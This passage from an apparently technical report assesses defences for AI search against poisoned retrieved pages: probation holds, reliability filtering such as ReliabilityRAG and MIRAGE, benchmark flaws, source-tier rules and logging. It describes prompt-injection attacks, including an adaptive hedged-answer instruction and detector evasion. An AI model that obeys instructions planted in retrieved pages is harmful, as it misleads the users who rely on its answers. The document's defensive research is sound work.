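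These rates can go into the loss model. Suppose every item waits five minutes and only items flagged by the detector wait a day. Against the familiar attack, the extra wait prevents about 0.20 of loss per item and adds about 0.19 by delaying breaking reports, so it roughly breaks even instead of losing 0.7. Against the disguised attack, it adds the same loss but prevents only about 0.01. A selective hold can therefore be much better than a general one, but only if the detector recognises the attack.

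#### Rank, agreement and past reliability

Other defences filter the pages that a search returns, regardless of their age. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank as a sign of reliability. It answers the question separately from each page and checks the answers for contradictions. It then keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages.

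One test of the defence used questions about current events, with malicious instructions in one of ten retrieved pages. When the malicious page ranked first, GPT-4o-mini answered 49% of questions correctly without the defence and 70% with it. With no attack, it answered 77% correctly without the defence and 76% with it. In timing tests with other models, the defence added less than half a second.

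Shen and colleagues also let the attacker adapt. The malicious page now contained an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is wrong, instead of just B. The hedged answer rarely contradicts A. In a version of the defence that draws on 50 pages, the chance that a top-ranked malicious page survived rose from 61% to 72%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the hedged answer did less damage. That is encouraging, but it was only one attack, and the researchers say attackers who know the method better might do better.

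The method's mathematical guarantee applies only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages. In a data void, the attacker may control all of them. The method could also discard accurate news, because the first report of a change contradicts every older page.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimated reliability from a source's answers:

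1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Put a set of factual questions to each source and take the weighted majority answer to each.
3. Score each source by how often it agreed with the majority, ignoring questions it couldn't answer.
4. Turn the scores into new weights and repeat until they settle.

This method correctly judged 93% to 95% of the claims made by two politicians, but only 80% of those from an X account that posted breaking news, because few other sources had covered the same events yet. Corroboration therefore gave the weakest evidence about new claims, which are the ones a probation period is for. In the simulations, each source had a fixed error rate, so none built up a good reputation before starting to lie.

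*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes both of these methods as reliability-aware filtering.

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on agreement between pages and gives a site's reputation only a small weight. If the retrieved pages contradict each other too much, or too few sites support the claims, the software ignores the pages and the model answers from memory.

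| Retrieved pages | GPT-4o-mini's factual score without MIRAGE | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85% | 88% |
| Half corrupted | 54% | 83% |
| All corrupted | 40% | 78% |

The last result is less impressive because the model scored 76% with no pages at all. Answering from memory also doesn't help with today's events. The main version rejected the evidence for 12.8% of questions with clean pages, a kind of false hold. Eletter and colleagues created the false pages by having a model edit clean ones, so the errors could contradict each other. A campaign that repeats one lie everywhere would be harder to catch, and they acknowledge that such a lie may look trustworthy.

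Researchers have studied changing evidence less. *RADAR* (2026) tested a defence on a stream of documents that grew over time. Malicious instructions succeeded 18% of the time from the first position and 9% from the 25th. The defence did better than the older ones in the comparison but was still far from safe.

#### Are these results too good?

Some published tests of defences against poisoned documents probably make the planted text too easy to detect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 of these tests in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. In at least eight, the planted text contained the user's exact question. Another five had a different clue, such as unusual length or a passage repeated several times.

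Removing the giveaway question from one well-known set of planted passages raised the share that one published filter missed from 19% to 76%, though searches still returned 93% of the passages.

Twelve of the 21 tests, including Shen and colleagues' test and *RADAR*, didn't report how many honest documents the filter blocked at the setting it would actually use. When Kumar and Sahaym built a filter based on Shen and colleagues' contradiction check, it blocked 42% of clean documents. A model may still answer well without those pages because others often contain the same facts, so accuracy scores don't show most of the harm to honest publishers.

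Kumar and Sahaym's own detector did no better against someone who knew how it worked. That attacker got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it.

Baidu's test comes closest to everyday use. In blind comparisons, reviewers preferred the new answers to the old ones more often than the reverse, by 2.7% of comparisons after the system changed how it judged sources, 3.5% after it began to date the information rather than the page, and 4.2% after it began to check individual claims. But nobody was trying to fool the system, so these results concern ordinary web quality more than manipulation.

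Liu and colleagues suggest further warning signs, which they also haven't tested: accounts that suddenly change topic, near-identical posts on several platforms, and new pages that AI services cite unusually fast.

### How could a source earn a tier?

Nobody seems to have tested rules for earning, losing and appealing tiers in AI search, so the following rules are only suggestions.

A source should move up when reviewers have checked a random sample of its work. The number of items they need to check depends on the harm they want to prevent. With *h* = 50 and *v* = 1, permanently blocking a page makes sense if the chance that it is manipulative exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Kumar and Sahaym used the same kind of threshold for their detector. To be 95% confident that less than 2% of a source's work is manipulative, reviewers would have to check about 150 items and find none that are.

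A new local newspaper can't supply 150 articles in its first week. Twenty clean articles would show only that its rate of problem articles is probably below 14%. At that point, a middle tier would let the service use the newspaper's new reports without delay but with a label, which it could remove as the record grows.

The sample should consist of original claims. Otherwise, a forger could copy accurate news for three months and earn a perfect score. Hwang and colleagues' method has this weakness, since a source can agree with the majority by repeating well-known facts. An original report that others later confirm is much better evidence of a source's reliability.

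Neither age nor a lack of complaints should matter much. According to Liu and colleagues, companies that sell visibility in AI answers routinely use tools to "warm up" accounts before posting from them. Google's fact-check database had entries for only 67 of the 2,672 domains in *CRED-1*, so most doubtful sites have a clean record there only because nobody has checked them.

A tier should also apply only to the subjects a source has covered. A long record of accurate phone reviews should help an account on questions about phones, but it is no reason to trust that account on medicines. Baidu's old rules gave a specialist phone reviewer a low rating because the reviewer was an individual rather than an organisation. The new rules gave credit for the specialism, but also for an audience of more than 100 million, which a small repair site will never have.

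### How could a source lose a tier?

A newspaper shouldn't lose its tier over one honest mistake, especially if it promptly publishes a correction. Penalising such mistakes would give newsrooms a reason to hide them. A pattern of invented claims can justify a lower tier. Recent behaviour should count for more than older behaviour.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) proposes rating a site by its articles and giving less weight to those from earlier years. That works when a site's credibility declines slowly. But all of this year's articles get the same weight, so the rating of a site that started publishing lies last week would still benefit from everything it published in January.

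A service should suspend a source's exemption immediately when the source changes suddenly. If hackers take over a news agency's account, for example, the agency's past accuracy can't be used to predict whether the next post is accurate. The service should check with the agency and restore its tier once it has control of the account again.

When a domain changes owner, its tier should reset completely. Carlini and colleagues cite attackers who exploited the trust people still had in the domains of defunct banks.

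The service also has to decide how much to remove. Xu and colleagues compared three ways to withdraw poisoned documents after approval. All three removed all of the poison, but they differed in how many honest documents they removed with it:

| What the service withdraws | Share of removals that were honest documents |
|---|---|
| Everything from the source | about 83% |
| Everything from the same batch | about 43% |
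| Only the poisoned documents | 0% |

The narrowest option looks best here because the experimenters knew exactly which documents were poisoned, which a real operator often won't know. One bad article justifies removing that article and its copies, while a hacked account justifies removing everything it posted since the break-in. The operator should withdraw a whole source only when the evidence implicates the people who run it.

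### How could a source appeal?

Publishers can't appeal a hold they don't know about. Search companies already give site owners tools that show which of their pages are indexed. An AI search service could offer a similar tool that also shows a page's probation status and a short reason, such as "no independent source yet". It shouldn't publish exact thresholds, because that would help spammers.

A person who didn't make the original decision should handle the appeal, and the deadline should suit the subject. A week may be fine for a site about medieval coins but is too long for a flood warning. If nobody answers in time, the service could use the page with a label until somebody rules on the appeal.

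Appeals can also be fraudulent. Carlini and colleagues mention that people have taken over email addresses at expired domains, so a message from the right address doesn't prove that the publisher who earned the tier sent it.

Because people may also report accurate pages they dislike, a complaint should only move a page up the review queue, not trigger a hold.

### What should an operator log?

Without records, an operator can't tell whether a probation period is working. These entries would cover most of what it needs to know:

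| Log entry | What it shows |
|---|---|
| When the crawler first saw the page and when users could first get it | The real length of the hold |
| When somebody found a problem and when the page last appeared in an answer | How quickly the service acts on a warning |
| Why the page left probation: approval, corroboration or expiry | Whether anyone actually checked it |
| The page's status each time an answer used it | How many answers relied on unchecked content |
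| Which older page took the place of a held one | Whether the hold produced outdated answers |
| Appeals and their results | Some of the false holds |

The second entry should record when the page stopped appearing in results, since a page marked as hidden may still be returned. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the database kept returning hidden documents for about a third of a second under some settings. On the web, stored copies can last for days. Xu and colleagues also recommend keeping the record of a withdrawal for as long as any backup exists, because restoring the backup could otherwise bring the page back.

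Appeals and fact-checks miss false holds that publishers don't notice and manipulation that nobody has found yet. To measure these, the operator has to check random samples of both held and released pages.

Suppose a service releases 990,000 pages in a month. Reviewers check 500 at random and find two that are manipulative. The best estimate is that the release included about 4,000 manipulative pages, but the true number could easily be between 500 and 14,000. A larger sample would narrow the range. The operator could also sample more heavily from pages that appear in many answers, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total.

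The operator could also measure *F* and *L* instead of guessing them. It could randomly assign low-risk pages to waits of an hour, a day or a week, then compare how many problems reviewers found by the end of each wait and how many questions the pages would have answered during that wait. Medical claims and emergency warnings should stay out of the experiment.
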